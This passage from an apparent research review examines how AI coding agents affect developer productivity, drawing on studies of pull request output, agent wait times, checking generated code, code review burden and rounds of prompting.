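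From January through April, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than the model predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be noise. The researchers also ran the same calculation with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect. This check makes a flaw in the method less likely, but it can't rule out that early adopters had unusually productive projects in the new year.

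These engineers already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and agent features in their editors, so the 24% measures only what command-line agents added. The gain over working with no AI could be larger. The 24% also applies only to people who were merging code regularly and chose to adopt the agents as soon as the rollout began.

The researchers also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more when they used them on five or more days. Engineers may use the tools more in weeks when they have more coding to do, which would produce the same pattern.

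Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, tried to rule out that explanation using 43 weeks of records on 16,223 Microsoft engineers. With active coding time and browser time held constant, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks without it. If the pull requests were comparable, each took 29% less coding time. This is the closest any of these company records come to measuring time per task, and the result held up when the researchers checked whether the pull requests were smaller or the work was easier. However, the engineers still chose which weeks to use Copilot heavily.

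### A company that told its developers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. He and colleagues analysed the records of 802 developers there, covering 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, so the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

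The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, is accurate only if the two groups' output would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

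Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached 46% above the earlier level with the amount of use seen in April 2026. The rest of the doubling happened for all developers at about the same time in early 2026, whether or not they used the logged tools. Better models or automated reviewers may have caused it, but the data cannot separate their effects from those of other changes at the company. The 46% estimate is also uncertain. When the researchers compared new users only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, the estimated gain fell to between 14% and 18% and was no longer clearly different from zero.

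People may inflate the count when a target is public, so He and colleagues looked for signs of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces. They were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

The gain varied widely within the company. In repositories created since 2022, developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests. In older ones they produced 12% more, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The developers in METR's first trial also worked in old, large projects, and they were slower with AI. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and the lightest users gained nothing, but productive people may have used AI more because they had more to do.

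### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because by the time of the study many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. They distinguished between autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work on whole tasks alone. They did not estimate a separate effect for chatbots, because people use them on many platforms and for many purposes besides coding.

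Commits, the measure of coding activity, rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when developers also used supervised agents, and 180% with all three kinds of tool. The effect shrank at each step from written code towards finished software.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
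| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with further work, such as review and integration. If AI multiplies what enters a stage by a factor $A$ and the human work at that stage stays fixed, the stage's output rises by the factor

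$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight of the incoming material in the stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily incoming code can replace human work. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low and makes $\rho$ equal to −3. In a hypothetical stage with $\theta$ of 0.5, doubling the incoming code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Any increase beyond that adds at most a fraction of a percent, because output is then limited by the number of people available to review and assemble the code.

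The model keeps human effort fixed, although developers who save time on writing could spend some of it on review. It also treats each stage as a single kind of work. But it explains the falling numbers in the table even if all the measurements are correct.

The same researchers looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

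Other company studies also report more output, but the size of the increase varies widely. LeadDev describes a University of Chicago analysis of 1,000 organisations in which Cursor's agent greatly increased output without raising the rate of fixes or reverted changes. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that earlier studies with direct records of AI use reported increases in merged pull requests ranging from a few percent to more than 60%.

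### Why more output need not mean less time per task

Counting merged pull requests measures how many pieces of work developers finish, but not how long each one takes. Output and time per task differ most when developers run agents in the background. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, it takes 100 minutes from the first prompt to the finished change, which is 67% longer, but needs only 30 minutes of the developer's attention. A developer who works on similar tasks while the agent runs could finish 16 in an eight-hour day instead of eight.

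A senior developer in Murphy-Hill and colleagues' survey said that coding assignments often needed five to ten clarifying prompts. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes, for a total of 50 minutes to two and a half hours, not counting several more prompts to report errors. The developer still found the tool useful because they could review other people's work or attend meetings while the agent ran.

AI also leads people to take on work they would otherwise have skipped. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI models, includes a survey question about the main value of coding agents. Of the 74 respondents who gave a substantive answer, 31% named speed on their usual tasks, 30% named work in unfamiliar code or technologies, and 24% described exploring or attempting a wider range of tasks. A Microsoft engineer in the other survey reported making "larger changes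 that I never would have taken on in the past." Such work raises output, but there is no completion time without AI to compare it with, because the developer would not have done it.

AI may also shift some of the work to other people. At the company that set out to double its output, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the time spent on reviews is not counted in the code author's own time. Developers who later take over the code might lose time as well. In an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professionals, Borg and colleagues (2025) asked new developers to extend a Java web application that others had written with or without AI. They found no significant difference in how easily the code could be extended, so at least on that application, the time saved did not lead to extra maintenance work.

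Output counts have one advantage over timed tasks, because time lost to failed prompts lowers a developer's monthly total even if nobody records it. A timed trial captures that loss only if the developer submits the task, finishes it and remembers to count the failed attempts.

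## Waiting for the model's output

A developer who does other work while an agent runs may finish more in a day even though each task takes longer. Any gain depends on how long the waits are and how much time the developer loses by switching to other work and back. In the time account, $w$ is the average wait per round.

### What makes up a wait

In a plain chat, almost all of the wait is the time the model takes to generate text. It produces one token at a time, so longer answers take longer. Zhu and colleagues measured a median speed of about 47 tokens a second for Claude models and 34 for the models behind Codex. At 47 tokens a second, a 500-token function takes about 11 seconds.

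Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds to the developer's wait. In the logs, reasoning made up about 41% of the tokens Codex's models produced. Becker and colleagues expect a trade-off, because models often perform better when they generate more text but take longer to do it.

Waiting longer for a better answer saves time if it removes enough rounds of prompting. In the earlier example, each round took ten minutes, including three of waiting, and a task with three rounds took 35 minutes. If longer reasoning doubles the wait to six minutes but reduces the task to two rounds, the task takes 31 minutes. The developer saves time as long as the extra wait is under five minutes a round. If the faster model would also have needed only two rounds, the longer reasoning adds six minutes to the task.

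An agent's tools add to the wait. Reading a file takes milliseconds, but building a project or running its tests can take minutes, and a faster model would not shorten that time. Only 4% of the tool calls that Zhu and colleagues logged lasted longer than a minute, but these calls accounted for 85% of all tool time.

Failures make waits longer still. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot's agent traffic from the first week of June 2026, covering 3.2 million users. Among the slowest 5% of terminal commands, failed ones took 48 times as long as successful ones. In about 9% of turns, the agent went through a long series of failures and retries, typically making 36 model calls before it reported back. In about 8% of sessions, the agent also had to stop and summarise a conversation that had grown too long for the model, and summarising took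 a median of 22% of the turn's running time.

### How long the waits last

The project website for TraceLab, Zhu and colleagues' logs, gives the distribution of response times, measured from the user's message to the agent's final answer. The average is 3.7 minutes, slightly below the paper's 4.3 minutes. Liu and colleagues report the same measure for Copilot.

| Response time | 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex | Sample of Copilot agent users |
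|---|---|---|
| Median | 26 s | 63 s |
| 90th percentile | 5.5 min | 6.5 min |
| 99th percentile | 37 min | not reported |
| Mean | 3.7 min | 6.6 min |

For Copilot, a few very long turns pull the mean of 396 seconds above the 90th percentile, so fewer than one turn in ten lasts as long as the mean. The slowest tenth of turns accounts for at least two-thirds of the time that Copilot's agents spent running. Even if every other turn had taken as long as Liu and colleagues' percentiles allow, those turns would contribute only about 131 seconds to the mean.

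In a typical request, nearly all of the wait is for the model. The median request in TraceLab had 18.5 seconds of model time and 0.3 seconds of tool time. Across all requests, however, tools took 61% of the total time and the model 38%, because the few very long requests were mostly spent running commands. Liu and colleagues found that in sessions with more than one turn, the model took a median of 14% of the elapsed time and tools took 2%. These results conflict less than they appear to because Liu and colleagues describe a typical session, in which long commands are rare, whereas a few long commands can dominate TraceLab's totals. The TraceLab developers were also using agents to build and evaluate research systems, which may involve unusually long runs.

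Users spend much less time waiting for agents than agents spend idle between messages. In TraceLab, 91.6% of session time passed between the agent's last activity and the user's next message. Most of this came from sessions that people left open for hours or days. With each gap capped at one hour, the human share falls to 64%, with 22% for tools and 14% for the model. TraceLab labels the human share "human thinking," but it includes reading the output, writing the next prompt, and unrelated activities such as answering email and sleeping. The median gap was 86 seconds, more than three times the median response time.

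Liu and colleagues call these gaps "user idle time," although the agent is idle and the user may be reviewing code. The gaps took up a median of 80% of elapsed time in sessions with more than one turn. The median gap, from the last model call of one turn to the first call of the next, was 2.9 minutes. Liu and colleagues also report a median of 25 minutes between turns, but this is hard to reconcile with their median session length of 4.2 minutes, so 2.9 minutes is a better guide to a typical gap. On this evidence, the developer takes longer than the agent in an ordinary round, and a faster model would save less time than the developer might expect.

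### Direct waiting in the METR trial

Only a minority of developers in METR's first trial, which used the tools of early 2025, said they spent significant time waiting. One told Becker and colleagues that the AI needed a couple of minutes for larger refactorings (restructuring code without changing what it does), and another used Twitter while waiting. A third said he was "never waiting for more than like 20 seconds."

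The labelled screen recordings put waiting at about 4% of the time on tasks with AI allowed. This is enough to estimate how much of the 19% slowdown came from direct waiting. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, it takes 119 with it, and 4% of 119 is about five minutes. With instant output, the task would take 114 minutes:

$$1.19 \times (1 - 0.04) \approx 1.14$$

Tasks would therefore still have taken about 14% longer with AI, so direct waiting explains only a small part of the slowdown.

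The calculation assumes that the labelled recordings represent all the tasks. They lean towards shorter ones, and longer tasks may have involved longer waits. But even if waiting had taken up 8% of the time, tasks would still have taken about 9% longer with the waiting removed. The calculation also assumes that developers would have worked the same way with instant output, though they might have sent more prompts.

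The 4% share applies to the tools of early 2025. In the more recent TraceLab sessions, an agent was running for about 36% of the time, with long gaps capped at an hour. The TraceLab data don't include whether anyone was waiting for the agent, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But a developer who watched the agent the whole time it ran would have spent far more than 4% of the time waiting.

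### Waits too short for other work

The larger loss of time may come from what developers do while they wait. Programmers used to wait for their code to compile, and they learned roughly how long it took. In the blog post *Did we just swap "compilation time" for "completion time"?*, a software engineer argues that waiting for a model interrupts work in a similar way but is harder to predict.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, studied these waits, which they call "agent micro-waits." They first interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company, four of them software engineers and the rest designers and researchers. They asked each person to walk through two or three recent waits, because people tend to describe specific events more accurately than their habits.

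Ten of the 12 participants said they often watched the agent, hoping to catch mistakes early. This sometimes worked, and one stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the running record of its steps hard to follow and felt watching was a waste of time. Eleven had also switched to other work during waits, and seven had turned to their phones or social media. Participants found it hard to choose between watching and switching because they didn't know how long a wait would last. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour."

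Pu and colleagues then tested a tool called Sidecar, a second chat panel next to the agent's own. It reads what the agent is doing, lists decisions the agent has made without being asked, and suggests ideas, but it can't change the agent's work. Sixteen people each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without, in varying order. Eight built small web applications with an agent running Gemini 3.7 Flash, and eight generated short videos. The researchers told them to spend the waits as they normally would.

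Without Sidecar, the median wait was 76 seconds. People left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time on other tabs. With Sidecar, they left during 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time on other tabs. They also rated their attention as less scattered, at 3 on a seven-point scale compared with 6 without the tool. But filling the wait with thinking about the task took more mental effort, which they rated 5 with Sidecar and 2.5 without it.

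These results show that people often switch away during waits of little more than a minute. Pu and colleagues did not test whether the tasks finished sooner, so we can't tell how much time people lose this way. The 35% may also be too high for programming, since people switched away more often while making videos, when the screen showed little more than a spinner. The participants had no stake in the results, and five mentioned the novelty of Sidecar as a reason for using it.

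Some of them said that people who answer email while an agent works still have to check whether it has finished, failed or stopped to ask a question. Six people complained that this pulled them back from a side task. Because they were also monitoring the agent, the email probably took longer too.

Some of the time away is useful, however. Pu and colleagues cite research showing that short breaks can help people sustain their attention, and some of their interviewees didn't want every wait filled. A developer who looks out of the window for a minute may work better afterwards, but timing the task would count that minute only as lost.

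### The cost of returning to a task

Programmers keep a lot of information about a task in mind while they work on it. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (Starr, Mann and Storey, 2026) draws on interviews with 12 professional developers and describes how they build up this context as they make progress. A developer who loses part of it during a wait has to rebuild that part before they can judge the model's output.

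People who are interrupted typically take 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to their work, and most do two other tasks first, according to UC Irvine's *Neuroscientists say multitasking literally drains the energy reserves of your brain* (2016). The figure, which comes from UC Irvine informatics professor Gloria Mark, is often cited as the time it takes to regain focus, but it includes time spent on those other tasks. It also describes office interruptions in general, rather than programmers glancing at their email while an agent runs.

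The METR trial gives another reason not to apply this figure to every wait. Its tasks took two hours on average, so the slowdown amounted to roughly 20 minutes per task. Losing 23 minutes even once per task would account for the entire slowdown, leaving none of it to reviewing, prompting or failed attempts. Developers must therefore lose much less time to an ordinary switch.

Logs from code editors show a modest rise in window switching among people who use AI. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 800 developers who used JetBrains editors between October 2022 and October 2024. Half had used JetBrains' AI assistant every month since April 2024, and the other half had never used it. The researchers counted how often each person returned to the editor from another window, such as a browser. The monthly count grew by about 6.4 each month among AI users and fell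 by about 7.6 each month among the others. At that rate, after two years AI users would return to the editor about 150 more times a month, or roughly seven more times per working day.

The logs can't show that AI caused the difference, because people who adopted the assistant may have been changing how they worked for other reasons, and the comparison group could still use ChatGPT in a browser. The logs also count each return the same, whether the person was away for three seconds or an hour. They end before coding agents became common, so they provide little evidence about the longer waits for agents.

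Developers may not notice such a change. Sergeyuk and colleagues also surveyed 62 developers who had used AI for coding. About half saw no change in how often they switched context, while 26% thought they switched more and 21% less. One who switched less explained that they no longer had to leave the editor to search Google.

### Doing other work during the wait

Many developers give another agent a task during long waits. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly ran several agent sessions at once. Most had at least seven years of coding experience. They consistently said they started another session because they were waiting for the first, and eight typically ran three sessions at once. They estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several sessions running and 49% with one.

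Doing other work during a wait saves time only if the wait is longer than the time lost by switching away and back. Suppose a developer loses two minutes this way. Switching during a 26-second wait loses time overall, whereas switching during a six-minute wait leaves four minutes for other work. The slowest tenth of Copilot turns contains at least two-thirds of the agents' running time, so most of the time worth recovering is in a small number of long waits. Developers can't be certain which waits will be long, but a request that involves a full build or a large test suite will probably take longer.

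Long absences can also slow down the next reply. AI providers temporarily store the work a model has done to process a conversation so that it doesn't have to repeat it for every new message. Liu and colleagues found that most of this stored work was still available after a gap of up to two minutes, but almost none was after ten, so the model had to process most of the conversation again before it could answer. They don't say how many seconds this adds.

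Running several agents also creates extra work. The developers that Long and colleagues interviewed had to divide tasks so that agents didn't edit the same files, and they had to remember which window belonged to which task. Some agents stopped to ask a question and waited because nobody noticed. One developer who ran five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine."

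Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a tool that helps developers plan such work and shows which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 developers, who each worked on similar sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, the developers completed 63% more tasks in the same time than with their usual setups. Fourteen preferred the tool, though the developers didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents' work.

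The 63% measures how much improved coordination helps people who already run agents in parallel. It does not compare running agents in parallel with using one at a time. Long and colleagues cite an account of a developer who used four agents and finished projects in half the time it would have taken to do the tasks one by one. If that is typical, four agents double the speed rather than quadruple it, as one would expect when one person has to direct and check them all.

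An agent can also divide a task among several sub-agents, which might shorten the wait without the developer having to switch tasks, but this doesn't always help. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes an agent that sent 17 sub-agents to investigate how a program behaved while none worked on rebuilding it. Most of the work that determined the finishing time still had to happen in sequence. Liu and colleagues found a similar limit in Copilot, where the median turn had only 1.15 model calls running at once because each step usually depended on the result of the previous one.

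Working in parallel also makes it harder to say how long a task took. Suppose two tasks take 30 minutes each by hand. With an agent, each needs 20 minutes of the developer's attention and 20 minutes of the agent running by itself. If the developer works on one task while the agent runs on the other, they finish both in 40 minutes instead of 60.

A developer who records the time from start to finish would report 40 minutes per task, 33% longer than by hand. One who records only the time spent paying attention would report 20 minutes per task, 33% less than by hand. If switching between tasks adds five minutes of attention to each, the two take 50 minutes together and the saving falls from 33% to 17%.

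Developers in the first METR trial also sometimes worked on several tasks at once, so this problem existed before agents made it worse in the repeat experiment. Someone waiting for a particular bug fix cares about the time from start to finish, and in this example the agent makes that time longer.

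## Reading, checking and repairing generated code

The developer has to decide whether to keep each output. In the time account, $c$ is the average time spent checking per round and $f$ is the time spent on the final clean-up. Someone who needs a chart once can check the generated script by running it and looking at the chart. But a developer who adds code to a shared project may still be responsible for it months later, when it fails on an input that nobody mentioned in the prompt.

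The developer first has to work out what the generated code does and why, which takes effort because they didn't choose the approach. They then run the code, test edge cases, and compare it with the rest of the project, where a function for the same job may already exist. Developers spend much of this effort on code they never use. In METR's first trial, for example, they accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated.

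### A plausible function with a hidden fault

Imagine an online shop that gets its prices from a slow outside service. A developer asks a model for a function that remembers each price, so that the shop doesn't have to request it twice, and receives this Python code:

```python
prices = {}

def get_price(product, currency):
    if product not in prices:
        prices[product] = fetch_price(product, currency)
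    return prices[product]
```

The code is tidy and it runs. If the developer requests a lamp's price in euros twice, the second answer comes back immediately and matches the first. But the function stores each price by product without recording the currency. If one customer sees the lamp at 40 euros and the next shops in yen, the function returns the stored 40, and the shop sells the lamp for 40 yen, which is well under one euro.

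The repair takes a minute at most, because the function only has to store each price under both the product and the currency. Finding the fault may take much longer, since the developer has to think of trying two currencies. The function also never requests a price again once it has one, so a price change has no effect until the program restarts. That is harmless if the shop changes its prices once a year but serious if it changes them every hour, and a reader can't tell from the code how often they change.

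### Whether reading takes as long as writing

Some developers doubt that experts gain much from code that needs this kind of checking. They argue that experts have to understand any code they answer for, which means reconstructing the reasoning behind code they didn't write. If that takes as long as writing the code themselves, the time spent prompting and waiting is lost. *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who thinks AI can do 70% of a task in a few minutes, but that the last 30% takes nearly as long as the whole task did before, partly because the developer has to review the AI's code thoroughly.

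A developer can often check code without reconstructing all the reasoning behind it. A test that requests the lamp's price in two currencies takes a few minutes to write, catches the fault in the shop's function, and will catch it again if a later version reintroduces it. Small changes are also easier to check because the reader has less to keep in mind. Some code needs little checking because little depends on it. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that someone coding alone on a project nobody uses yet has a different problem from a team that looks after a decade-old application.

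However, tests only catch faults that somebody thought to test for. If the model also writes the tests, they may omit the second currency too, so the developer has to read them as well. Agents make it harder to keep changes small. According to an engineer at the travel company Agoda, people can't read every line when agents produce thousands of lines an hour (InfoQ, 2026). The engineer contrasts reading every line with the opposite extreme, "vibe coding", in which people ship whatever the model produces with minimal checks.

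The evidence supports the premise that developers have to check generated code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) covers 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, but 45% of the merged ones needed further changes first. So only about 46% of all the pull requests were merged as submitted, even though the developers had presumably looked them over first. Reviewers also ask for changes to handwritten code, so AI doesn't account for all of those revisions.

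The premise that reading takes as long as writing has much less support. In GDPval, the test of AI models on professional tasks, experts needed only about 27% as long to assess work as to produce it. Most of that work was not code, and an assessor comparing two documents has less at stake than a developer who has to maintain code. In METR's first trial, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of developers' time. Neither study timed the same programmers reading and writing the same code, but both suggest that reading is usually quicker.

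Reading can be much quicker than writing and still use up the gain. Suppose an expert can write a fix in 20 minutes. With AI, each round takes two minutes of prompting, three of waiting and $20r$ of checking, where $r$ is checking time as a fraction of writing time. If the first output is good, the expert saves time when

$$5 + 20r < 20$$

which means that $r$ has to be below 0.75. If the first output is wrong and the second needs an equally careful check, $r$ has to be below 0.25. At GDPval's ratio of 0.27, the fix takes about ten minutes with one round and 21 with two. An expert who reads almost four times as fast as they write would then lose a little time whenever the model needed a second attempt. In practice a second check is often quicker because the expert already knows the code, unless the model has rewritten most of it.

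### How programmers spent their time with Copilot in 2022

*Reading Between the Lines*, by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure checking directly. It studied GitHub Copilot's autocomplete as it was in August 2022. The researchers gave 21 programmers at a large organisation a short task each, such as writing tests for a function or building a simple statistical model. The tasks took 12 minutes on average.

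Straight after the session, each programmer watched a recording of it and labelled what they had been doing from one Copilot suggestion to the next. The 12 labels included "Writing New Functionality" and "Thinking/Verifying Suggestion." The researchers asked for the labels immediately because a video of someone who has stopped typing doesn't show what they are thinking about.

Verifying suggestions took the most time, at 22.4% of the average session, while writing new functionality took 14.05%. Activities that exist only because of Copilot, including verifying and editing suggestions, waiting for them and writing prompts, took 51.5% in total. The figures varied widely between participants, and 11 of the 21 had never used Copilot before. The share for verifying may be too low, because participants who checked a suggestion and then typed new code before the next one appeared labelled the whole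 stretch as writing.

These shares don't show that verifying code takes longer than writing it. Copilot reduced the time programmers spent writing by producing part of the code, and nobody did the tasks without it for comparison. Autocomplete also makes suggestions without being asked, and programmers accepted only 34% of them, so they spent some of their checking time on code they didn't want. A developer who asks for a function in a chat reads fewer unwanted suggestions but has more code to check at once.

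The more lasting finding is that programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it properly, either to see it with normal colouring in the editor or to see what Copilot would suggest next. In one example, Copilot wrote a class line by line, and an early line called a function that Copilot didn't suggest until later, so the programmer could not have judged that line when it appeared.

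Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Some of this difference may exist because people put off checking suggestions that were incomplete anyway. But measuring time only up to acceptance misses much of the checking and repair.

### Survey evidence on checking and debugging

For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers who already used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first round had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, with 95 people answering both. Participants rated whether they spent more or less time designing, writing, refactoring, reviewing, testing and debugging when using AI.

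About 82% of the engineers said they spent less time writing code. Most also reported less time on the other activities, but writing fell the most, and over the six months the balance shifted modestly towards checking. They therefore didn't report that checking grew by as much as writing shrank. However, the questionnaire didn't list directing a model and correcting its mistakes as a separate activity. Vella and Blincoe call this "supervisory engineering work" and suggest it may have taken up some of the time saved elsewhere. The ratings ran from "much less" to "much more", so they can't be converted into minutes.

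Afroz and colleagues surveyed people in 56 open-source communities and kept 415 valid responses, about 82% of them from people with more than five years of experience. Frequent AI users reported finishing tasks faster and producing more, but also reported a heavier code review burden and continued mental effort to verify output. The differences were small, and the median ratings of frequent and infrequent users both stayed within the range the researchers treat as no change.

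*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 57 employees at a technology company, 42% of whom had more than 20 years of experience. Although 88% felt AI made them more productive, many kept only 25% to 50% of the code it generated. If they read all of it before choosing what to keep, they read two to four lines for each line they kept.

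Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs one of the largest annual surveys of developers. In 2025, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 66% of respondents said they ran into AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code was more time-consuming. These are shares of respondents, so they don't show how often the problems occur or how long they take to fix. Afroz and colleagues mistakenly cite the 66% as the share of developers who spent more time on debugging than they expected.

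The shop's price function is an answer of this kind. It is harder to deal with than code that crashes, because a crash at least shows the developer where to look. Finding the fault also depends on skills that people may practise less when AI writes their code. In Anthropic's trial with an unfamiliar Python library, engineers who used AI did worse on a quiz afterwards, and Scientific American reports that the gap was widest on debugging.

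### The cost to colleagues

In most companies and many open-source projects, a colleague also has to approve the code, and measuring only the author's time leaves out the time this colleague spends on it.

The largest study of the time this work takes is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). Its August version uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work. The data cover about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and updates in Jira, a task-tracking program. They also show when each firm adopted AI assistants, which suggest code in the editor or through chat, and when it adopted agents.

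Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences, which He and colleagues applied to individual developers, to compare firms that adopted the tools at different times or not at all. They argue that these firms would otherwise have developed similarly, because adopters first have to run pilots and get legal and security approval, and the time this takes has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. But a firm reorganising its engineering for other reasons might also adopt agents early, which would distort the comparison.

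After firms adopted assistants, lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, though only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents had a larger effect, with increases of 30%, 20% and 23%. These figures are averages for whole firms, including employees who never used the tools, so the effect on a regular user is probably larger.

Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues, which teams close when the code goes into use, and resolved "epics", which are whole features or projects. Both increased slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Issues might have become bigger, which would hide a real gain, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average didn't change.

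They attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of pull requests for changes. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, reports that review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The share sent back rose from 13% to about 25%.

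At these rates, a firm that used to submit 100 pull requests a month and had 13 sent back for changes would submit 123 with agents and have about 31 sent back. The number that pass review without changes would rise from 87 to about 92, an increase of only 6%. Authors can fix and resubmit the others, but each one takes more of their time and the reviewer's.

The shop's function shows why faults take longer to fix at this stage. If the author finds the fault by trying a second currency before submitting, fixing it takes a few minutes. If a reviewer finds it the next day, the reviewer has to explain it, the author has to return to code they had stopped thinking about, and the reviewer has to read the new version. Delays can also create more work. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on projects that receive more changes than people can review, describes pull requests that become so outdated that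 nobody can merge them.

The extra revisions may be due to poorer drafts or to stricter review at some firms. Pull request size can't explain them because, according to Pipeline Mag, pull requests didn't get significantly larger. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the engineer's company had started to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. The data can't separate the two causes, but either one takes up reviewers' time.

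Chen and Stratton released an updated version on 14 November, with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarises its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Change after firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
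| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | small rise, could be chance | +13.7%, borderline |

The estimate for resolved issues is now above 12%, the upper limit in the August version. The new data cover five more months, with better agents, but the set of firms also changed, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is due to the agents. Finished work now seems to rise, though by much less than the amount of code.

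The time in review includes the wait for a reviewer to start, which grew by 59.9%, and the review itself, which took 58.5% longer. Firms can't easily add reviewers, because people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

Developers' bug reports did not increase significantly, which Woodruff takes as a sign that reviewers catch the extra faults before release. But Jira reports don't record how serious a fault was, and firms that pay to track their engineering may review code more carefully than others.

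Reviews did not slow down in every study. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents began contributing there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. The clearest effect of agents was to make pull request descriptions 76.8% longer, which gives reviewers more to read. Developers also tested their code somewhat more, which may save reviewers some work.

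## Writing the prompt and correcting the result with more prompts

A developer who finds a fault in generated code can fix it by hand or describe it to the model and ask for another version. Asking again often takes less effort, but each additional round of prompting adds to the total time.

### Why the first prompt is rarely complete

The developer who asked for the online shop's price function didn't mention that a price depends on the currency. They knew this but saw no need to write it down until the code ignored it. A complete request would also have covered how often prices change, what to do when the outside service is down, and whether the project already has a way to store such data.

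In real conversations, developers supply these details as they go. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, analysed 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot in 11,579 sessions between September 2024 and March 2026. They used a language model to sort the messages by purpose. Developers asked for something new in only 5.9% of messages, and for changes to existing or half-finished code in 24.8%. In another 7.2% they pointed out that the code ran but was not what they had wanted, and in 24% they reported a failure.

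Opening messages averaged roughly 1,000 characters, about twice the length of later ones. Many later messages were very short, and a third of all messages had 50 characters or fewer. A message like "Nope, still gray" takes seconds to type and makes sense only in the context of the earlier conversation. Tang and colleagues describe such messages as low-effort probes. If the model works out the fault from three words, the developer doesn't have to diagnose it, and if it doesn't, they can add detail in the next message.

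Developers sent some of the extra prompts because they had changed their minds after seeing the result or because another part of their system had changed, not to correct a mistake. They would have had to make some of those revisions when working by hand too. More than half of the sessions ended within three messages, but those developers may have stopped because the code was fine or because they gave up.

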